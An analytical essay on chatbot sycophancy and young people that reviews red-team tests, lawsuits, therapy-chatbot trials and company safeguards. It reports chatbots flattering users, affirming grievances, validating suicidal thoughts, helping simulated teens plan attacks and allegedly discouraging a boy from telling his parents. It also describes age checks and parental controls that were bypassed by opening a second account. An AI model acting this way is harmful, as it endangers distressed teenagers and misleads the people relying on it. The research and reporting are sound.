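Someone who wants revenge usually believes that the other person meant to hurt him and deserves to suffer for it, and that nobody else will act. A chatbot could strengthen any of these beliefs without approving of violence. If it tells a boy that a shove in the corridor was obviously deliberate and that the school has failed him, he may decide on his own to retaliate.

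Chatbots seem much less agreeable than usual, however, when a teenager mentions a weapon. Clark's third character, a 14-year-old boy whose enemies had threatened him, wanted to take a knife to school for protection. Nine of the ten chatbots refused to support this, and the tenth approved on condition that he use the knife only as a last resort. All ten suggested that he involve an adult. His situation closely resembles that of the fifteen-year-old who wants a knife after a beating, and the replies are the best available evidence that high rates of agreement about everyday quarrels don't carry over to weapons. But this evidence comes from one researcher putting a single request to ten chatbots.

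A much larger test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN seems to contradict it. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in late 2025 and presented ten chatbots with 18 scenarios, such as school shootings and attacks on synagogues. International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports 720 replies in total. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of replies, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%.

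Clark asked chatbots to approve of carrying a knife, whereas the Center's researchers mainly asked for practical information after hinting at their purpose. A chatbot can answer such a question without endorsing the plan or connecting the question to the hints. A few replies did more than provide information. DeepSeek wished one would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!", as beSpacific's *Killer Apps* notes.

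| Test | Role played | What the researchers tested | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Three teenagers aged 14 to 16 | 10 chatbots, 60 requests for approval | Explicit support for a harmful plan | 32% |
| Brewster and colleagues | Adolescents in three kinds of emergency | 25 chatbots, 75 conversations | No referral to a specific source of help | 27% for assistants, 89% for companions |
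| Center for Countering Digital Hate, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | Three 13-year-olds | ChatGPT, 1,200 replies | Harmful advice or information | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, violence | 13-year-old boys | 10 chatbots, 720 replies | Help with planning an attack | More than half of replies, for 8 of 10 chatbots |

Only Clark's test, of these four, isolates affirmation. None of them shows how a teenager would have reacted to the replies.

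In the clearest documented case of a chatbot affirming a young person's plan for revenge, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in December 2021, armed and intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. He had told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. A court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. Chail had tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family before he used Replika, so the chatbot encouraged a plan he already had.

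In other cases, the chatbot's role is less clear. OpenAI staff flagged the account of the person who later carried out the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. The company banned the account but failed to alert the police. These facts don't establish that ChatGPT affirmed the plan. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

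Delusion and violence can also occur together. Stein-Erik Soelberg, an adult, killed his mother and then himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about his suspicions. Daily Journal (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause his estate's case while a state court hears the case about his mother's death.

### The lawsuits over young people's deaths

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in 2024. He had talked for months with a Character.AI chatbot, which discussed suicide with him without urging him to tell his family or a professional. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the main claims to proceed. The judge held that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than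 the ideas expressed in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The parties settled before the court decided whether the app had caused the death, Mondaq reports.

Families in Texas had filed a similar suit against Character.AI in December 2024. They alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. If that is accurate, the chatbot affirmed his grievance in a way that could have encouraged violence.

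In the best-known case against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matt and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had first used ChatGPT for homework. According to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the family claims that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him instructions. They also allege that it discouraged him from telling his parents. Fortune (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

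OpenAI denies blame. In its answer to the court, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Metz reported for Bloomberg. Both sides could be right about the transcript, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline repeatedly and still agree with a boy's reasons for not calling it.

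In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped Raine with other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that describes eight of them. Five concern deaths, and only two of the dead were minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. The others were 23, 26 and 48. No court has published a ruling on whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

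Lawyers filed more suits in October 2026, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced him over three months of philosophical conversations that he could not live a good life, and that it raised these subjects unprompted. If so, ChatGPT persuaded him of something new, which is different from sycophancy, though its agreement could have strengthened the belief once he held it. Transcripts could show whether Habib or ChatGPT expressed the belief first.

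Google faces a similar claim. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, coached her in a suicide plan. The case has since moved to a federal court in California.

Eight American states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, and cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. A case about what a company told parents depends less on proving why a particular child died. Because companies have introduced safeguards since the first suits, the older transcripts may also be a poor guide to current products.

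### Why cases can't give a rate or prove a cause

Lawsuits reveal only some of the cases in which something went wrong, because a family can sue only if it finds the conversations, connects them with the death and can get a lawyer. They also leave out cases in which a chatbot helped, such as by persuading a teenager to wake her parents. Zuromski and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Those students can't know what they would have done otherwise, so the survey can't prove a benefit any more than a lawsuit can prove harm.

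Pew found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, so we should expect roughly that share among teenagers who die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The share who had discussed suicide with a chatbot would probably also be high, since people in distress look for someone to tell. Transcripts of these conversations, however many, would not show that chatbots raise the risk. Researchers would need to compare suicidal teenagers who received affirming replies with otherwise similar teenagers who did not.

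A transcript can prove that a chatbot affirmed a suicidal belief, which refutes any claim that safeguards always work. It can also show the order of events, such as a user rejecting a paranoid idea on Monday and adopting it on Thursday after the chatbot has defended it. But it leaves open whether something outside the chat, such as an event at school, changed the user's mind in between. Chail's chat log could be misleading on its own, because he began trying to get close to the royal family before the log starts.

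Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users to see whether their suicide risk changed. They propose one in which high-risk adolescents share their chatbot transcripts and answer short questions several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to. Researchers could then see whether a young person felt worse in the hours after an affirming reply than after other replies. A bad mood might still cause both the conversation and the decline, but the study would at least include conversations that ended well.

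### How many users are in crisis

Only chatbot companies can count how often their users mention suicide or show signs of psychosis. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares imply about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

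OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis, false alarms would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% estimate. The system could also miss many people, particularly teenagers who hint at suicide without mentioning it outright. The estimates cover users of all ages, so they don't show how many were adolescents. They also describe only the users' side of the conversation, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often ChatGPT had agreed with them.

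## What continued use gives and takes away

For someone to talk a boy out of a harmful belief, he has to mention it, they have to disagree, and he has to take the objection seriously. The argument's fifth premise is that these steps don't all happen in time. A chatbot could make them less likely by making him feel he has already talked it through, or by making a friend's doubts seem unkind by comparison. But some young people have nobody they can tell, and without a chatbot they would keep the belief to themselves.

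### When there is nobody else to tell

For *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 adults, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for advice on mental health, sexual health and relationships. Several had turned to a chatbot because they felt they had no one else. One lesbian participant, who was considering whether she was non-binary, lived in "a rural, religious area" and thought a chatbot would judge her less than the people she knew. Another asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation before they had come out. A participant who had been suicidal said the chatbot had suggested many ways to get help. Another used chatbots because they were free but would have preferred a therapist "in all cases".

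The fifth premise depends on other people's views being healthier than the young person's own. A gay fifteen-year-old may believe that something is wrong with him because his family has always said so. His family won't correct that belief, and a chatbot that tells him he is neither ill nor wicked may be the first to contradict them.

Averaged over 15 situations in which someone might want advice, the survey's LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, although the comparison group had only 13 people. The survey therefore doesn't suggest that LGBTQ+ people in general depend on chatbots. The English school survey found the reverse among trans and gender-diverse students, who had more than twice the odds of using AI for support. Adults may need chatbots less than students do because they can choose their friends and move away from home,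 but Hobbs's sample is too small to tell.

Participants also disagreed about sycophancy. One complained that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear", so users may never question their own behaviour. Others wanted validation, often because they had no comparable support from people. Those who most welcome a chatbot's agreement may therefore have the fewest friends to question it, and may also have the most to lose if their conversations leak. One transgender man avoided telling chatbots about his identity because he feared leaving a record the government could find.

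Many young people with supportive families can't get professional help either. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), the Harvard researcher Hao Yu says that only half of Americans with mental health needs receive treatment and that child psychiatrists are especially scarce. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson says there are an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A provider who saw 30 of them a week would need about a year to see each one once.

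A chatbot may also help a young person say something for the first time. Adolescents and young adults are less likely to seek help over sensitive matters such as physical and sexual abuse (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*). A girl whose uncle has abused her could type what happened, learn that it was a crime, ask what a teacher would have to do if she told one, and then work out what to say first. Some of Hobbs's participants said that chatbots had made them feel better prepared to discuss treatment with professionals. No trial seems to have tested whether this kind of practice leads more teenagers to tell an adult. If it does, that would be one of the strongest reasons to want them to use chatbots.

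The best-supported benefit is short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the chatbot can't account for all of the improvement. Even an hour's relief is worth having if it lets someone sleep. However, a girl can feel better because a chatbot has calmed her down or because it has agreed that her friends are to blame, and a mood questionnaire would not distinguish the two.

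### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers have tested therapy chatbots over weeks or months, often with students. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, in which college students either used Woebot for two weeks or received written information. Woebot taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning gloomy thoughts and planning enjoyable activities. Its users' depression scores improved more than the other group's, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but their anxiety scores did not. In another trial, students who used a similar chatbot called Tess for two to four weeks reported less depression and anxiety.

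Feng and colleagues reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants and combined the results of 26. Chatbots reduced mental distress by 0.35 standard deviations compared with the control groups. This means a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less distressed than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if chatbots did nothing. The effect was 0.43 for depression and 0.37 for anxiety. Chatbots had no detectable effect on positive feelings such as enthusiasm.

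In trials, chatbots did better than a waiting list or reading material, but they had no significant advantage when the control group received an active alternative, such as the usual treatment. People may improve partly because someone has given them something to do and they expect it to help. More than half of the trials also lost over a fifth of their chatbot users before the end, and those who stay are often the ones who find a treatment useful. Users frequently complained that the chatbots were repetitive.

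Few of these results are about children. Feng and colleagues looked for participants aged 15 to 39, and included a trial if more than half of its participants were in that range or if their average age was, so a trial whose participants averaged 35 could count as evidence about "adolescents and young adults". The student trials come closer, but a 20-year-old university student who volunteers for a study is still very different from a 13-year-old who has just seen a stabbing.

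A longer trial followed university students with psychological distress for 12 weeks. Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, reports that Anat Shoshani and colleagues found modest improvements in anxiety and depression and no serious adverse effects. The trial paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), reports that students who felt a stronger working bond with the chatbot used it more and improved more. The bond may have helped them, or students who were already improving may have bonded more with the chatbot.

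The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot based on a large language model that its developers at Dartmouth College trained on material reflecting good psychotherapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages compare users with their earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list, but the trial can't show whether they did better than they would have with a human therapist.

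### Why a good result for Therabot says little about ChatGPT

Most of the chatbots in these trials could not have been sycophantic the way ChatGPT can. Of the 31 trials in Feng's review, 18 used chatbots that followed fixed rules, 10 used chatbots that chose replies from a database, and only three used a generative model, which composes new text. If a boy tells a rule-based chatbot that his friends have betrayed him, it can only give him a reply that somebody wrote in advance, such as a question about the evidence, and can't invent reasons why he is right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, also note that most earlier reviews covered these older designs.

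Therabot generates its own text, but its developers built it to give therapy. They also warn that generative chatbots can become dangerous in a crisis without clinician oversight. A teenager using ChatGPT at home has no clinician watching, and nobody has screened her for psychosis or suicidal thoughts. She may also use it for hours, whereas a trial usually sets the number of sessions. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues' caution that nobody has trained or evaluated existing companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms.

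Still, an untested product may work. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to use a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to use ChatGPT, or to use neither, for three weeks. ChatMind guided people towards a small step that might improve their situation, while the ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them. Depression scores improved by nearly the same amount in both chatbot groups, and more than in the group without a chatbot.

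| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Reduction in depression (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | College students | Written information | 0.44 |
| Various, 17 trials combined by Feng and colleagues | Mostly aged 15 to 39 | Various | 0.43 |
| ChatMind, tested by Kuta and colleagues | Adults, average age 38 | No chatbot | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT, tested by Kuta and colleagues | Adults, average age 38 | No chatbot | 0.44 |

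The trial was too small to show that ChatGPT works as well as ChatMind, and either could plausibly have a moderate advantage over the other. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey, and only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The improvements, about 2.5 points on a 27-point depression scale, were smaller than the 3.3 points that clinicians usually consider noticeable to a patient.

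These participants talked mainly to GPT-4o, one of the most sycophantic models tested, and on average they still became less depressed than people without a chatbot. That should count against any claim that sycophantic chatbots are purely harmful to unhappy people. But a depression questionnaire measures sleep, appetite and mood, not whether someone has become surer that her sister hates her. A chatbot could improve those symptoms while strengthening that belief, and none of these trials would have detected it.

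### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for effects on relationships instead of symptoms, in five preregistered studies of 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026. In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what they would want from a conversation about it, either with a chatbot or with someone close to them. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from a person than from a chatbot, but wanted practical advice equally from both.

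In the second study, 391 people discussed their problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher for understanding (by 0.54 standard deviations) and reassurance (by 0.73), but no higher for practical advice. Understanding and reassurance were also what people had said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

The third study is the most relevant to whether chatbot users still hear from people who might disagree with them. Before talking to one of the chatbots, 592 people named someone they would normally ask about their problem. Those who then used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). A girl who feels this way after using a chatbot may not ring her sister, who would have told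 her that she was being unfair. The researchers did not check, though, whether participants went on to talk to the person they had named.

In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, most of them about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

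| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How much more inclined people were to ask friends and family for advice than the chatbot | Preference 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic chatbot, on a 7-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 with the sycophantic chatbot, 5.70 with the neutral one, on a 7-point scale |
| How much better people felt understood by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points with the sycophantic chatbot, 0.56 with the neutral one |
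| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility (willingness to admit one might be wrong) | No detectable difference |

By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. They felt no less understood by other people than the neutral group did, but the researchers' analysis suggests that coming to see the chatbot as comparable to their friends made ordinary conversations seem less satisfying. They felt better straight after each session, but the sycophantic chatbot did not make people happier overall than the neutral or challenging ones did.

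People with the sycophantic chatbot also said more often that they intended to follow its advice, which was more self-centred and less considerate of other people than the other chatbots' advice. Some of the harm may therefore come from users acting on the advice. If a chatbot encourages someone to skip a friend's birthday, the friend's reaction could make her less satisfied with her social life, even if she judges conversations the same way as before. The researchers suggested that users might also have begun to think worse of the people they quarrelled with, but their separate experiment on blame did not support this.

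These results are harder to interpret because the neutral chatbot's replies lacked comfort as well as agreement. People's preference for asking the chatbot depended most on how well it seemed to understand them, and their certainty about their own views did not explain that preference. A warm chatbot that never endorsed a bad idea might therefore have appealed to them just as much. Reducing sycophancy could improve a chatbot's advice but still leave its users less satisfied with their friends.

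### How much a fifth of a point matters

The difference in satisfaction is too small to spot in a particular friend or child. It was 0.19 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 0.2 standard deviations, and both groups were fairly satisfied. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

The result on satisfaction is also uncertain. Of the study's four main outcomes, the sycophantic chatbot affected only people's preference for where to seek advice. Satisfaction was a secondary measure that the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. They asked about it in weekly surveys, which the group without a chatbot did not fill in, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

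A small average effect can still matter if it reaches enough people, because some of them will come to need help as a result. Suppose 50 people in every 1,000 are so dissatisfied with their relationships that they begin to withdraw. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the number rises to about 74. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users, although most of them, unlike these participants, do not discuss personal dilemmas with it several times a week.

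Nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing after three weeks. People might get bored with a flattering chatbot, or they might gradually stop confiding in friends. Participants felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by, even though the researchers cleared its memory after each conversation. Commercial chatbots that remember a user's history might strengthen that feeling.

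The effects were no larger for people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, which is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy mainly affects lonely people. But the participants were adults who already had friendships and habits to rely on. For a thirteen-year-old who is still learning what a good friendship feels like, three weeks is a larger part of her experience, and the comparison with a chatbot might influence her more. This is a guess, since the study included no teenagers.

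Users are unlikely to solve the problem by choosing a less agreeable chatbot, since 54.6% of the people in the fifth study preferred the sycophantic version after trying all three.

### Loneliness and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. It randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to how lonely or dependent people became. But those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in ways that caused them problems.

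The trial can't establish that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use and lonely people have more reason to keep using a chatbot. Someone whose boyfriend leaves her in the second week might also become lonelier and send more messages because of the breakup. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all affects loneliness, and the researchers did not vary how often the chatbot agreed with people.

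A trial at the University of British Columbia did include students who didn't use a chatbot. According to UBC's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot was no better or worse than the journal.

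Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that students' bad moods did ease right after they talked to Sam. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students paired with each other may have benefited from giving support as well as receiving it, since students showed far more empathy towards each other than towards Sam. A fellow student can also invite you to a party, and a third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end. However, the human pairs had the advantage of meeting briefly in person before they began texting. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to someone with no friends.

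### A simulated classroom

In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Rin Tamai and Yuya Dan simulate classrooms because researchers can't give one school a sycophantic chatbot and another school none, then watch friendships for a year. Each classroom has 20 students who chat, quarrel and make up according to fixed rules. When a student's stress is high, the program may send a message to a chatbot that replies in one of six styles, such as affirming, blaming or proposing solutions. A second language model then determines how the reply changes the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI.

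Tamai and Dan ran ten such classrooms for 50 simulated days. In all ten, the affirming chatbot left students less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than in a classroom without one. A chatbot that told students to stop consulting an AI and face reality did worse on other measures, leaving them more stressed, less happy and more likely to stop attending school. The chatbot that calmly proposed solutions had no consistent effect.

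These results depend heavily on the simulation's rules. Every way of handling a worry without the chatbot, even keeping the worry secret, increases a student's self-reliance, so a student who uses the chatbot automatically misses that gain. Trying to make up with a classmate always works. Dependence on AI makes a student more likely to consult the chatbot again and less likely to talk to classmates. In each random draw of events, the chance of a friendly chat is 42% for a student whose dependence is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 18% for a student at 0.9. The programmers chose these numbers without calibrating them to real students.

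The simulation is useful mainly because it sets out a possible chain of events. Once a student's dependence reaches 0.4, the program makes her tell the chatbot that nobody in her class understands her and that she feels calmest when talking to it. An affirming reply makes her more dependent, so she confides in classmates less and has fewer chances to find out that they do understand her. Researchers could look for this pattern in real classrooms. The affirming chatbot also appeared to lower stress slightly, but this finding is less reliable. It reversed when the researchers reduced how strongly each reply affected the students, because the students then got less relief from the chatbot than they would have from the friends it displaced.

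### Replacing people or adding to them

Much of the dispute about chatbots depends on what young people would do without them. In the British Columbia trial, texting a chatbot helped students about as much as writing in a journal, but less than texting another student. Freeland Fisher argues in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that people make better companions than chatbots only if someone asks them to show up. The researchers in the trial gave each student a partner and told them to write every day, but outside a trial, a lonely student usually has to find that person herself.

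The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley thinks that chatbots can't replace people even when the conversation goes well. According to Fortune (2026), he believes that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because it doesn't give users the sense of "being known by another person". But Ibrahim's participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. Perhaps they would have felt differently after a year, or during an illness, when they needed practical help. Jacobson, who helped to develop Therabot, says that nothing replaces in-person care, but he hopes that software and human therapists can work together, particularly for people who currently get no care.

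So far, the evidence is more consistent with chatbots supplementing human support than replacing it, at least in the short term. The people with a sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, and most of the English students who used AI for support had other help too. But time together is a poor measure of whether friends get the chance to disagree, because a girl can spend every lunchtime with her friends and no longer tell them what worries her. Her parents and doctor may not know to ask, since most young Americans who use chatbots for mental health advice have not told an adult. Even if she tells a friend, the friend may not correct her, as friends who co-ruminate may agree with each other's worst fears.

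The fifth premise is therefore probably true of some young people and false of many others. It is most plausible for those Hobbs and colleagues describe, who have nobody to turn to. But the chatbot isn't the reason nobody helps them, and taking it away would not give them someone who could. For a teenager with family and friends, the danger is that after using the chatbot she feels she has talked enough and doesn't confide in them.

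How soon someone has to step in depends on the belief. If a girl wrongly thinks her friends dislike her, one of them may have months to show her otherwise, and a chatbot that agrees with her may only prolong her misery. But if a boy plans to take a knife out tomorrow, someone has to step in this evening. If he spends the evening with a chatbot and goes to bed feeling that he has talked it over, the objection his mother would have made at the weekend will come too late.

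## What companies and lawmakers can change

A company can train its chatbot to disagree more often, make it behave differently with teenagers, or stop teenagers from using it. Lawmakers can require any of these, and some have begun to.

### Training a chatbot to disagree

Developers can reduce sycophancy by changing the examples a model learns from. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google wrote artificial training examples in which a user gave an opinion about a claim, but the claim's truth did not depend on that opinion. A short round of training on these examples reduced how often models repeated users' opinions by up to about ten percentage points. Reducing sycophancy is harder in conversations about personal problems, which seldom have a known right answer to train on. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues retrained Llama-8B on advice questions, the model validated users much less but still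 accepted their premises almost as often as before.

GPT-5's results were similarly mixed. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. It also reported that, in early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. But in the independent ELEPHANT tests, GPT-5 failed to challenge unsupported assumptions about 95% of the time. OpenAI seems to have removed much of the flattery without teaching the model to question users' assumptions, which would do more to help a boy who is wrong about his friends.

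Companies can also change when people rate the replies. Preference training normally records what a rater likes at the moment of reading. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had raters judge a shopping assistant's advice only after seeing a simulation of what happened next. The assistant became more truthful, and the people it advised made better purchases than those advised by an assistant trained on immediate ratings. A shopper soon finds out whether a television has the right features, but a girl may need months to learn whether she was right to drop a friend. A company would have to keep a record of something very private until she could rate the advice. No published study seems to have tested this method on emotional advice.

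Developers can also train models directly to acknowledge a user's feelings while questioning the belief behind them. In October 2025, OpenAI described an update to GPT-5 that it had prepared with more than 170 clinicians. In one example, a user believes that passing aircraft are targeting them. The model replies that this must be frightening, then explains that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 52% fewer unsatisfactory replies from the updated model about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, and they judged the text of the replies, not their effect on users.

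This kind of training need not make a chatbot cold, but warmth and accuracy do conflict to some extent. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Gemini gave in to users about three times as often when told to be both accurate and warm as when told to put accuracy first. The warmer version may still be better for a distressed teenager, who can close a chatbot that lectures him.

### The commercial cost

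A company that makes its chatbot less flattering also risks upsetting users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and within days of the release OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-4o back. A week later it made GPT-5 "warmer" and said its own tests found no increase in sycophancy. It didn't withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said 0.1% of users were using the model each day. That figure understates how common attachment to GPT-4o was, because people on the free service could not choose it.

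Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to fix sycophancy, because people trust sycophantic chatbots and return to them, and they call for outside accountability. The complaints about GPT-5 partly support this conclusion. But users may have missed the old model's warmth more than its agreement, in which case a company could reduce the agreement, keep the warmth and lose few customers. The first company to try this would still take the risk of losing customers alone, which is one argument for a rule that also binds its competitors.

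### Separate rules for teenagers

Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over, and in December 2025 it added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, models should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage relationships and help offline, and treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. Models should also take extra care over self-harm, eating disorders, romantic role-play and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users of any age.

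These rules describe what OpenAI wants its models to do, and only tests can show whether the models do it. The main independent tests with fictional teenagers date from 2025, so they mostly predate the principles. Someone could repeat Clark's 60 requests for approval in a few days, using accounts registered to 15-year-olds and adult accounts. The comparison would show whether the rules for teenagers make ChatGPT less likely to endorse a teenager's plan to spend a month alone in their bedroom.

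*AI chatbots and teens' mental health* (Moen, 2026), a guide for parents, summarizes similar recommendations from the American Psychological Association's June 2025 advisory on AI and adolescents. The Association recommends protective default settings, regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, fewer features designed to prolong use, and links to a crisis line. Of these, the reminders are the least promising remedy for sycophancy, because telling adults that advice came from an AI did not weaken its effect on them.

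All such rules depend on knowing who is a teenager. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how old an account is, when the person is active and how they use the service. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would apply the teenage rules to 90 teenagers and 45 adults, and miss 10 teenagers. Flagging users on weaker evidence would catch more of those 10, but more adults would then need to prove their age with a selfie.

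California's new law avoids some of this by using an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, though that works poorly on a shared family tablet. The law also lets a company skip age checks if it applies most of the children's protections to everyone. For sycophancy, this seems the better approach, because the experiments that found harm were all on adults and a chatbot can question a doubtful premise without knowing the user's age.

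### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use it, and turn off its memory. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that the teenager may be about to harm themselves, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for the *Washington Post*, tested the controls when they were released. He got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he wrote about suicide on the linked account, the alert took about a day to arrive. OpenAI may send alerts faster now, but a teenager can still open a second account.

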